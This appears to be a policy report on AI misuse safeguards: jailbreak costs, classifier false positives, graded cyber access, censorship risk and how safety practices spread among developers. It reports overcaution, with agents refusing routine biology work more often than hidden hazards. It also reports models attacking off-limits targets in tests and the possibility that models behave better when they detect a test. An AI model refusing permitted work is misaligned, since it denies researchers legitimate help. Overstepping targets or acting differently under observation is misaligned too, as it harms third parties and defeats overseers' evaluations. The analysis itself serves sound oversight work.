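In Gray Swan's November competition, success at breaking safeguards depended heavily on the attacker. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, of which 2.8% broke a model's safeguards. But only 1,179 people, about a quarter, had any success, and they averaged 133 successes each. The 2.8% average is therefore too high for most participants and far too low for the best.

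| Tester | What it measures | Best-protected model | Least protected model |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| UK AI Security Institute | Expert time needed for a universal jailbreak (two models) | over 7 hours | 10 minutes |
| Timm and colleagues | Cost of finding a universal jailbreak among common attacks | over $14,000 | $58 |
| Cisco | Share of attacks that succeed | 8% | 88% |
| Gray Swan | Share of messages that succeed in a public competition | 0.3% | 11.4% |

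Nobody can convert one of these measures into another. The first two come closest to what a safety case needs, because they concern the effort of finding a jailbreak that an attacker can reuse. The percentages are better for spotting change, because a tester can run the same attacks on every new model and quickly see whether it is worse than the last.

### Scores that also count harmless answers

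A model could get a perfect score on every test so far by refusing every request. The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, released in December 2026, penalises this. According to Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of related harmless requests it answers, and gives more weight to the refusals.

Suppose the score were an average in which the percentage of harmful requests refused counted twice as much as the percentage of harmless requests answered. A model that refused everything would get 100% on harmful requests and 0% on harmless ones, for a score of about 67. A model that refused 90% of harmful requests and answered 95% of harmless ones would score about 92. The second model is much more useful, and most buyers would rightly prefer it. But if the harmful requests it answered included the few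 that matter most to someone making a nerve agent, it would also be more dangerous than the first, despite its higher score.

The index combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether refusals survive common jailbreaks. It covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, and leaves out subjects such as political bias, where people disagree about the right answer. Artificial Analysis tests hosted models through their developers' own services, with any classifiers running, but runs open-weight models on its own machines without classifiers. That is the right approach for finding out what an attacker would face, but a company that plans to run an open-weight model behind its own classifier should expect better protection than the index suggests.

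Developers can train on the public tests, which is a weakness. Nvidia and Microsoft, which both make models, helped develop the list of risks that accompanies the index. Their involvement may make other companies more willing to use it, but is also a reason to want tests that the industry had no part in designing. The index is probably good enough for a business choosing a customer-service chatbot, but it can't replace expert red-teaming for a government that wants to know whether a model would help a terrorist.

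### What only someone inside the company can check

Much of the safety case in Clymer and colleagues' example depends on facts that outside testers can't see, such as whether the developer repairs its safeguards within a month. These testers work with the product as they find it, so they can check whether a jailbreak they know about still works. An embedded assessor, who works inside the company with access similar to an employee's, can look up when the company learned of every jailbreak and when it closed each one.

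An assessor can also check that customers get the same safeguards the red team attacked. A company might switch off a classifier for a large customer, or leave it off a model that only its own staff use, and someone with an ordinary account would never know. They also wouldn't know if the company had commissioned five red-team exercises and published only the most flattering one. The assessor can ask for all five, and find out how much the red-teamers earned for succeeding and whether anyone told them to stop early.

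Access to internal records also helps explain failures. A software fault let text past Anthropic's early classifiers. From the outside, this would look the same as a classifier missing the attack, but the two problems need different fixes.

To measure how much of a model's dangerous ability remains after a jailbreak, a tester needs to compare it with a version without refusal training, which the public never gets. To find out whether a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the tester needs to compare its answers in tests with those it gives in real use. The developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper has to assume that the two match, but an assessor with access to real conversations could check.

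Even an assessor inside the company would struggle to find attackers whom no safeguard flagged. The assessor could read a random sample of conversations, if the company's privacy rules allowed it, but serious misuse is very rare. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, and one of them gives real help with a weapon without being flagged. An assessor who read 10,000 of that day's conversations would have about a 1% chance of seeing it.

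## What safeguards cost honest users, and whether graded access lowers the cost

Serious misuse is rare, so an assessor can miss it, and even an accurate classifier can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose that one request in a million is harmful, and that a classifier wrongly blocks 0.05% of harmless requests. Out of ten million requests, 10 would be harmful, and the classifier would block about 5,000 harmless ones. Even if it caught all 10 harmful requests, only about one block in 500 would stop anything dangerous.

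The effect of 5,000 wrong blocks depends on who gets them, and they fall mostly on people whose honest work resembles an attack. If biologists send 1% of the requests and get all the wrong blocks, the classifier blocks 5% of their requests, or one a day for a biologist who sends 20. An agent doing a 20-step analysis for one of them would have about a 64% chance of being blocked at least once. If the wrong blocks were spread evenly across all users, someone who sends 20 requests a day would be blocked about once every 100 days and might barely notice. A laboratory that is blocked as often as the biologists may well move to a rival with looser safeguards, which gives the rival a reason to keep them loose.

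### How often safeguards block harmless work

The best figures for ordinary traffic come from Anthropic's classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues reported that the first version refused 0.38% of real requests, which would mean about 38,000 wrong blocks in the example above. Cunningham and colleagues measured a rate of 0.05%, or one request in 2,000, for the system that replaced it. The new design accounts for only part of the drop, because a later version of the old one had already reached 0.073%. Two intermediate designs refused under 0.04% of requests, but they needed far more computing power and were easier to break.

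These figures count all refusals, both correct and mistaken. Because real misuse is so rare, nearly all of the refusals are probably mistakes, except those given to people testing the safeguards.

An average over all of Claude's users is a poor measure of how safeguards affect biologists. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 107 biology tasks. Sixty-one were routine analyses adapted from published research, such as designing molecules that bind to a snake toxin, a step in developing an antivenom. The other 46 were invented requests that concealed a hazard. One was for ordinary help with producing a protein, and only the sequence in an attached file revealed that the protein was toxic. The researchers ran each task three times on 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it use files and tools. The models came from Anthropic, OpenAI,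 Google and xAI.

Depending on the combination, the agents refused 7% to 74% of the routine tasks and 1% to 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused routine work more often than hidden hazards. Anthropic's Opus models refused the most tasks of both kinds. Most refusals came from the companies' filters rather than from the model. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model declined only another 4%. Combinations that refused more routine tasks also refused more hazardous ones (correlation 0.91). Wintermute and colleagues think the filters were reacting to words such as "pathogen", which are common in honest virology, rather than to the biology.

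The comparison is harsh because the researchers deliberately hid the hazards in data that a filter can't easily interpret. Anthropic's models do much better in *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark that scores 52 models on how reliably they refuse high-risk biology prompts. Claude Opus 4.8 scored about 95%, while the lowest score, for DeepSeek-V3.1, was 5.6%. The routine tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal also carry some risk, and a cautious developer might refuse some of them. The results show that Anthropic's filters seriously hinder some biologists' work and give little protection against a hazard hidden in a file. They don't show that the filters are useless, or that they block 74% of all biology tasks.

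Letting the model think about a request before a filter blocks it may help. When Wintermute and colleagues asked agents to judge whether a task was safe instead of doing it, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of the hidden hazards, up from 13%. The gain was small, and the filters blocked so many requests that few judgements were left to count.

A company that can't afford to train its own classifier can download one, but it may face a worse trade-off between catching threats and refusing legitimate research. LatchBio, one of the two companies behind the benchmark, tried six freely available classifiers on 73 of the tasks. According to LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, Llama Guard 4 caught the most threats, 76%, but refused 55% of the legitimate research. Nemotron accepted 88% of the legitimate research but caught only 9% of the threats.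 Some of the classifiers' stated reasons were bizarre, such as "Sexual Content" for a project to control malaria through mosquito genetics. Most of these classifiers were not built for biological data, which made the test hard, but a small firm that installed one would still not match Anthropic's 0.05%.

The blocks are broader in cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) states that the company's generally available models have safeguards that "block most cyber work", and that it is still trying to reduce false positives for people who are just writing secure code. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* describes earlier complaints from developers and researchers who found that a new classifier blocked harmless requests and slowed their work. These complaints don't show how often harmless requests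 are blocked, because users don't report the ones that go through.

Honest users also lose access when a developer can't make a safeguard precise enough and holds back the whole model. This is partly why Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public. When it gave more organisations access in June, Anthropic said that a wider release needed very robust safeguards against cyber misuse, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. It said the difficulty was making them both strong and precise. The biology blocks that Anthropic later removed from Fable 5 suggest that precision is hard to achieve.

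### How graded access works

Much of this burden arises because developers treat a stranger and a hospital's security engineer alike when they send the same request. Graded access gives the developer more information about who is asking. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes OpenAI as shifting from restricting what models can do towards verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities.

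The engineer must first prove who she is. OpenAI lets individuals verify their identity on a website and companies apply for a whole team, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Her work must also be of an approved kind. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) lists reviewing code, sorting reported flaws by urgency, analysing malware and checking that a repair works.

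OpenAI then relaxes the classifiers for her account. In OpenAI's own example, a user asks for working code to exploit a published flaw, to check that a repair has fixed it. Ordinary GPT-5.5 blocks the request or offers a harmless substitute, such as a program that looks for out-of-date software. With trusted access, the same model writes the exploit, along with a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on. It still won't run the exploit against a live website; that requires GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group under stronger verification.

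Some requests stay off limits at every ordinary level of approval. For example, OpenAI still blocks credential theft and attacks on other people's systems. Anthropic warns approved customers by email that its classifiers will still block ransomware development, and includes a form for disputing blocks that customers think are mistaken.

The engineer accepts closer logging in return for fewer blocks. Anthropic requires members of its Cyber Verification Program to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. If the developer finds in the logs that she has started attacking a competitor, it can revoke her access. Losing that access is a more serious penalty than having an anonymous account banned, because she can open a new account with a new email address in a minute but can't easily get a new identity and employer.

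How much graded access helps honest users depends on who enrols. Suppose that 4,000 of the 5,000 wrong blocks in the first example fall on professionals who would qualify, that half of those 4,000 fall on people who enrol, and that enrolment prevents 90% of the blocks on those people. That prevents 1,800 wrong blocks and leaves 3,200. Some of the rest fall on students, hobbyists and programmers who don't think of themselves as doing security work and wouldn't apply. They may be worse off under graded access, because a developer that can direct professionals to a separate programme has less reason to be lenient with everyone else.

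### Programmes at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Anthropic first gave access to Mythos Preview to organisations. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and says that more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that the organisations added in June included power, water and healthcare companies.

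OpenAI opened Trusted Access for Cyber to individuals when it launched the programme in February 2026, and in April it announced an expansion to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to TechRound. The two companies' programmes have since grown more alike. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* that OpenAI's programme, now called Daybreak, has had two tiers since August. In October Anthropic merged Glasswing and the Cyber Verification Program into one programme. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) describes its three tiers.

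| Access | Who can have it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Work such as incident response and malware analysis |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations only | Authorised test attacks as well |
| Anthropic, Specialized | A small group that Anthropic vets with the US government | Testing power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers |
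| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Approved organisations and individual researchers | Defensive work |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved customers | Authorised test attacks |
| Google, Gemini 4 Argon | Vetted defenders first | Cybersecurity defence |

GPT-6 Cyber has the tightest access conditions of OpenAI's models. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model*, reports that only a select group of Daybreak Red customers could use it at its November launch, and that API requests must come from approved networks by default. OpenAI also trained the model to attack only the targets a researcher has permission to attack. In a test that placed easy, off-limits targets around the permitted one, GPT-6 Cyber attacked something off-limits in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor. This training matters more once the blocks are removed, because without it an honest customer's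 agent can do damage the customer never asked for.

Google's approach with Gemini 4 Argon is closer to the original Glasswing. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google launched the model in September but withheld it from the public for the time being. Under this kind of arrangement, verified defenders get the model early and everyone else has no access. Relaxing the classifiers on an already public model, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5, addresses false positives more directly.

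There is some evidence that defenders use the access they are given. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, by Anthropic's count, and its own scans of open-source software found 5,500 more by October. Over 33,000 of these have been rated critical or high in severity. The count comes from a survey of partners, and nobody knows how many of the flaws they would have found with an ordinary model. It also doesn't show how many flaws were repaired. Anthropic's *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission* (2026) says the company has not yet reduced the risk enough.

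### Who gets verified, and who decides

An attacker can lie about who he is or take over an honest user's account. Account takeover is probably the greater danger, because graded access makes some accounts much more valuable than others. If 5,000 people face fewer blocks and thieves take over one account in a thousand each year, attackers gain five accounts a year with access to an almost unguarded model, without needing a jailbreak. Since June, OpenAI has required individuals who use its most permissive models to log in with methods that resist phishing. Limiting access to approved networks also helps, because a stolen password is then of little use outside the company's network. None of this stops a malicious employee or a state-backed group with a convincing front company. Closer vetting for the highest tiers should make such attacks harder, but it is practical only while those tiers stay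 small.

Logging creates a separate risk because a security tester's conversations describe unrepaired weaknesses in clients' systems, which would be valuable to a hacker. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the arrangement as a trade in which specialists accept more surveillance to get the model without its filters. Anthropic lets a company that normally allows no retention set up a separate workspace for this work, which keeps the rest of its data out of the logs. A firm whose contracts forbid any retention would still have to choose between its clients and the programme. OpenAI may also restrict its permissive models for customers who want no records kept, especially when they reach the models through another company's platform, where OpenAI can see less of what they are doing.

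Graded access also requires someone to decide which uses are legitimate. In the pseudonymous blog post *Anthropic is drawing a brighter line around "legit" cyber use*, claudenews (2026) says the tiers are sensible but make Anthropic an arbiter of responsible research, with "a lot of discretion". A researcher whom Anthropic turns down can try OpenAI, which limits the harm from one company's bad judgement. This helps less at the top tier, where the US government takes part in the vetting and a foreign company might doubt that it would be treated fairly. SecurityBrief UK reports that OpenAI wants stronger verification and more automated checks so that it can widen access for legitimate users. An automated identity check leaves less room for favouritism than an employee's opinion of a project, but reveals less about what the applicant intends to do.

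Large organisations have an advantage in all of these programmes. O’Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, accepts that restricting the model is practical, but points out that big companies depend on open-source software whose maintainers have no corporate security budget. Price is also a problem for these maintainers. After the free credits, Mythos Preview was to cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. A scan that read 200 million tokens and wrote 10 million would therefore cost $6,250, a large expense for a volunteer, though trivial for a bank.

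The companies have responded mainly with money and free services. Anthropic offers open-source projects free regular scans, and its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces $35 million in credits for groups that work on open-source security. Individual maintainers can also apply for Anthropic's Defense tier. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders. These offers address much of the objection about price but help less with time, because maintainers who get 200 bug reports from a free scan still have to check them and fix the bugs in their spare time.

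### The same tools in a censor's hands

A classifier that recognises questions about nerve agents could be retrained to recognise questions about a massacre. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* that the methods developers use to prevent harm have no built-in purpose, so whoever defines "harmful" decides what the methods suppress. A government could replace the list of what Anthropic's classifiers block and keep everything else.

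China already does something similar. Ball and Hackemann cite reports that its internet regulator requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions that a model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Financial Times journalists watched a Chinese model, Yi-large, write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal, much as an output classifier would. Companies can also impose their own views. Elon Musk announced that he would "fix" answers from Grok that he disagreed with, and changes to the model's hidden instructions soon altered its tone and, apparently unintentionally, led it to praise Hitler.

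Censorship in one country can reach users elsewhere, because a developer that wants to sell in a large, restrictive market may find it cheaper to apply that market's rules everywhere than to maintain two versions. This hasn't happened with the American models' safeguards against weapons, but the possibility is a reason to watch what else developers block.

Some people would conclude that developers should stop building safeguards. Ball and Hackemann describe, without endorsing, the libertarian version of this view, which holds that adults should decide for themselves what to read, and that nobody expects Microsoft to inspect every Word document for dangerous content. On this view, jailbreaks protect access to information, like the software that lets people in repressive countries get round internet blocks. The comparison with Word is weak for the harms at issue here, because Word doesn't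 help a novice plan a virology experiment. Jailbreaks are also available to novices who want that help.

Others think the danger is exaggerated. A government that wants to control AI can ban foreign models, as China has done, and in liberal democracies courts and constitutions limit what a state can suppress. Censors also need good classifiers less than Anthropic does. Anthropic loses customers if it blocks 1% of harmless requests, while a state that controls the market can use a crude list of forbidden words and ignore the complaints. So reducing false positives to 0.05% helps honest users more than it helps censors. It still helps censors, though, because citizens who are blocked only on the few topics that matter to the government may never realise that anything is missing.

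Ball and Hackemann would let the research continue, but they want developers to disclose what their models suppress, at least to independent auditors, and they want enough competing models that users can go elsewhere. Both remedies suit safeguards against weapons fairly well, since an auditor can check that the list of suppressed topics covers nerve agents and not politics, without publishing the details. They suit graded access less well, because its identity checks and stored conversations would let a government find out who had asked a forbidden question, as well as block the answer. A company that collects such records to catch hackers has to be able to refuse officials who want them for another purpose, and companies in some countries can't refuse.

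## Whether safeguards spread from one developer to the others

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all now give vetted security professionals hacking help that the public can't get, and all three began between February and September 2026. This could be a race to the top, in which one firm's good practice spreads to the next. But the three firms also face the same danger, the same government and many of the same customers, so they might have made similar choices at similar times independently.

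### Who adopted what, and when

The dates are a reasonable place to start, though for probes they show when each company described the method, which may be well after the company began using it.

| Practice | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | September 2023 | December 2023 | May 2024 | Meta and xAI in 2025 |
| Biological-misuse classifiers or filters | May 2025 | July 2025 | August 2025 | xAI in August 2025 |
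| Probes or similar detectors | January 2026 | August 2026 | January 2026 | Not known |
| Restricted access to hacking abilities | April 2026 | February 2026 | September 2026 | Moonshot removed security training data in October 2026 |
| Embedded assessors | Promised in September 2026 | November 2026 | Not known | Six firms have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 |

Safety frameworks are the most plausible case of developers copying a safeguard from one another. Anthropic published the first on 19 September 2023. OpenAI's followed 90 days later, on 18 December, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policies. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its framework, it listed among the framework's successes that it had encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones. Williams and Freund, who don't work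 for Anthropic, also think that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's.

Governments were also pushing in the same direction. The White House obtained voluntary commitments from developers two months before Anthropic published its framework, and the first international AI summit took place in November 2023. Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit, and companies that published later had often promised a government that they would write one. Anthropic probably influenced what the frameworks look like more than when they appeared.

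By 2026, the law explains much of the activity. In May, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) to show how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice. But legal pressure isn't the whole explanation, because OpenAI still has its older framework, which includes practices that go beyond what the law requires.

Developers announced biological safeguards closer together in time. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a 2025 post on the AI Lab Watch blog, lists four models that their developers said might have dangerous biological abilities. Anthropic said this about Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, OpenAI about ChatGPT Agent in July, and Google DeepMind about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August. xAI also said it in August, about Grok 4, which it had released in July. All four companies said they had added safeguards, although they had previously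 said their models weren't dangerous enough to need them.

Four firms added safeguards within about three months, and the danger their models had come to share explains this timing better than imitation does. The models had improved together, and by then the leading ones outperformed almost all expert virologists on questions from the experts' own specialities. A firm that had promised to add safeguards at a certain level of ability would have had to act that summer, regardless of which firm went first.

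Other developers may have adopted classifiers in imitation of Anthropic, which published its Constitutional Classifiers in January 2025, describing the method and giving some evidence that it worked. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also used classifiers, though DeepMind disclosed almost nothing about its own. xAI said only that it had deployed "filters". If OpenAI's 2023 framework drew partly on Anthropic's, then Anthropic also indirectly influenced the safeguards that OpenAI's framework required in 2025.

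xAI's timing is different from the others'. It announced its safeguards about a month after releasing the model, whereas a firm acting on its own threshold would normally have them ready at launch. Pressure from rivals or critics seems a likelier cause here, although a late test result would look the same from outside.

Probes spread through papers that researchers at Anthropic and Google cited, as research ideas usually do. A cheaper detector saves money for whoever runs it, so neither firm needed competitive pressure to want one. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues still recommended that developers monitor their models' internal activity, which suggests that the idea had not reached every developer.

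OpenAI restricted access to hacking abilities before Anthropic did, as its programme for verified users is two months older than Project Glasswing. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI later limited the initial preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked it to, so that the model's capabilities could be assessed first. The request resembled an earlier one about Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Someone who knew only the dates would probably conclude that OpenAI had copied Anthropic in limiting the GPT-5.6 preview.

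Digital Journal reports that Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public. Google may have been following Anthropic's example, reached the same conclusion about its own model, or wanted to avoid becoming the third company that year to have the government intervene. Customer demand explains only part of the pattern. Security teams want a model that doesn't refuse them, which gives developers a commercial reason to offer verified access, but not to keep the model from everybody else.

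Embedded assessors are a more promising case for imitation, because the practice is unusual and OpenAI acted soon after Anthropic. Amodei promised it in September, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations. One of them, METR, was already working inside Anthropic, and an evaluator that works with both companies can bring terms and methods from one to the other even if the companies don't talk. However, both companies had also told the White House that they would hire outside auditors by the end of the year, so OpenAI had a reason to act regardless of what Anthropic did.

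### What companies give as their reasons

It is hard to find a developer saying clearly that a rival's safeguard persuaded it to build its own, which would settle the question. Anthropic says its policy influenced other developers, but this is Anthropic's account rather than theirs. Moonshot didn't credit another developer's example when it explained why it had limited Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability.

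The clearest statement about rivals suggests that competition can discourage safety commitments, because in it a company cites its rivals' conduct as a reason to promise less. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive, speaking to TIME, saw little sense in the company binding itself alone while its rivals were "blazing ahead".

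The lack of statements crediting a competitor is only weak evidence against imitation. A company gains little by telling customers that a competitor thought of something first, and its lawyers may not want it to say so.

### Uneven protection in 2026

Safeguards seem to have spread unevenly between developers. FAR.AI's July tests found that the cost of breaking a leading model's safeguards varied more than a hundredfold between companies. Timm and colleagues add that the weaker firms could have prevented these failures with methods that other developers had described publicly and were already using in their products.

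xAI's Grok is the most informative case, because Grok 4.5 closed the biological weaknesses that FAR.AI had found in Grok 4.3 but did no better in the other four fields. xAI can evidently build a working safeguard when it decides to. It did so in the field that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had protected first, as imitation would predict, but biology is also the field that worries governments and outside testers most. Neither influence had been enough to get xAI to match its rivals' protection against cyberattacks.

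The theory explains Google less well, since Google has plenty of money and expertise. It has put probes into some versions of Gemini, yet its filters stopped none of FAR.AI's undisguised cyberattack requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google may use the probes to flag suspicious accounts instead of blocking answers, or run them on other versions. Either way, the research idea seems to have spread between the companies more easily than the protection did.

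### The Future of Life Institute's index

The broadest comparison of developers is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its summer edition covers nine companies. Until 3 June, staff collected evidence on 37 indicators, including safety benchmarks, testing by outsiders and protection for whistleblowers. Seven experts then graded the companies in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. The institute averaged the grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.

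| Company | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade | Summer 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

Of the eight companies in both editions of the index, one improved, four got worse and three stayed the same. (One passage in the index gives OpenAI a C+, which would mean three got worse and four stayed the same.) The top three companies average 2.32 and the other six average 0.75. One would not expect these results if the leaders were raising safety at the others.

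But the index is only a rough measure of that. It covers much more than safeguards against misuse, and the summer edition added indicators for safety incidents and military use, which could lower a company's grade even if none of its safeguards got weaker. xAI got an F on current harms partly because of reports that Grok had generated sexual images of children, which has little to do with its biological filters. The institute also has to assume that official reports are true, and it relies mainly on what companies publish, so a company with good safeguards but poor disclosure would do badly.

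Meta was the only company to improve, moving from sixth place to fourth. Reviewers credited it with a more detailed framework, more testing and rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses relevant to catastrophic risks. Meta may have been copying the leaders, but legal deadlines explain the change at least as well, because it was one of five companies that published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Meta has also begun keeping its most advanced model proprietary, which makes classifiers and account monitoring more useful to it than when it released the weights of its best models.

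None of the three Chinese companies in the index has published a safety framework, and the Future of Life Institute attributes their ratings largely to Chinese regulation rather than to safety leadership. Reviewers found that Z.ai was more open than its Chinese peers and had built some safety research into its products, and that Alibaba Cloud did better on benchmarks than they expected. On this evidence, American firms' frameworks have barely influenced China's main developers. Moonshot, a Chinese firm the index doesn't cover, did limit a dangerous ability and publish the results, but it did so soon after China proposed export controls on AI that generates malware.

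Those who credit the law instead have to explain why Mistral came last even though it is based in the European Union, which has the strictest rules for advanced models. The institute finished collecting evidence two months before the European Commission gained the power to fine such companies, so the next edition will be a much better test of whether the rules work.

### What the frameworks copied, and whether firms keep their promises

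A company can copy the idea of a framework without copying the parts that would constrain it. In 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria. The median company scored 18%, and a company that adopted the best existing practice on each criterion would score 54%.

| Part of the framework | Median company | Best practice of all 12 combined | Difference in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
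| Governance | 20% | 75% | 55 |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% | 22 |

The largest difference is in governance. Anthropic scored 75% for describing a senior executive responsible for risk, for example, while the median score was zero. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Governance practices should be among the cheapest to copy, since appointing someone and writing down the job costs far less than running a classifier on every conversation. If companies tended to follow a leader's example, practices like these would probably have spread first. Anthropic could also have learned from its competitors, because its own 34% was 20 points below the combined figure.

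Written policies can understate what a company does. There is less evidence about whether companies keep their promises. Stelling and colleagues found only 12 companies worldwide that had published a framework, so at least four of the 16 that promised one at Seoul had not. In the summer of 2026, the Future of Life Institute still found no framework at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Mistral. It gave some credit for signing relevant commitments, but one reviewer dismissed those commitments as "generic and used only as a reference".

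A company that has built a safeguard may not be running it everywhere, a doubt the AI Lab Watch post raised in 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports a large example, in which Anthropic left the filters off on platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that this increased real-world risk, partly because the conversations were mostly short. But it changed its assessment of the risk from its models in February from "very low" to "low", and said it was more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about.

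This episode also shows why comparing firms by their known failures can mislead. The public knows about Anthropic's failure because Anthropic published it, while a developer that never checked, or checked and didn't publish what it found, would appear to have a better record.

### Clauses that let a firm respond to weaker rivals

Weaker safeguards can also spread from one developer to others. Several frameworks allow a company to consider a rival's weaker protection when deciding how much protection its own model needs. The reasoning is based on marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds when other companies' models already exist.

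Anthropic's policy had a narrow clause of this kind from the start. Williams and Freund explain that the 2023 version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer seemed likely to cause a global catastrophe. The clause in the second version, from October 2024, was much broader. Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

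By August 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had their own clauses making their safeguards depend on what other developers did. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first confirm that this had happened, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer". The decision would presumably rest with OpenAI's executives, since its *Preparedness Framework* lets them reject its safety advisers' recommendations, with oversight from a board committee. Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". xAI had no such clause.

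These clauses have a sensible purpose, since a company that holds back a useful model does little for public safety if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. But problems arise when every company reasons this way. Suppose nine companies have equally capable models and attackers always use the least protected one. If all nine models have safeguards, 1 in 100 attacks succeeds. If even one model has none, 10 in 100 succeed. The first company to remove its safeguards therefore adds nine successful attacks per hundred, and the other eight add none by removing theirs.

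Eight of the nine firms could then truthfully say that their own decision had made no difference. No firm could repair the damage alone, because attackers could still use the other eight unprotected models. In practice, many attackers don't compare models, so each firm's decision would add some risk. However, the firm that wants to release a model is also the one that estimates that risk.

OpenAI's promise to stay ahead of the weaker developer limits this only slightly. For example, if a firm's protection score were 60 out of 100 and its rival's were 10, the firm could drop to 11 and still be more protective. The condition about overall risk doesn't help much if the rival's model has already made that risk high. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* argues that the practice needs closer scrutiny, and notes that some companies that use it give no detailed justification.

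The history of these escape clauses resembles that of the frameworks. Anthropic broadened its clause in 2024, and within a year two rivals had similar ones. If the frameworks' history proves that good practice spreads, the same reasoning proves that escape clauses spread too. Shared circumstances could also explain both histories, since all three companies were worried about the same competitors.

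No company is publicly known to have invoked one of these clauses to lower a safeguard. OpenAI has promised to announce it if it does. Anthropic fears a situation in which a careful developer pauses while others carry on without strong protection, but its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, says this "has not yet arisen". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the company's August report discusses both the absolute and the marginal risk from its models, though that doesn't show that any release depended on the marginal figure. Anthropic now requires its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, to approve the report if marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead.

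Rivals have nevertheless affected what companies promise. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that Anthropic had always said it might do this if other developers didn't keep to similar commitments, though a company can rewrite its policy without invoking a clause in the old one.

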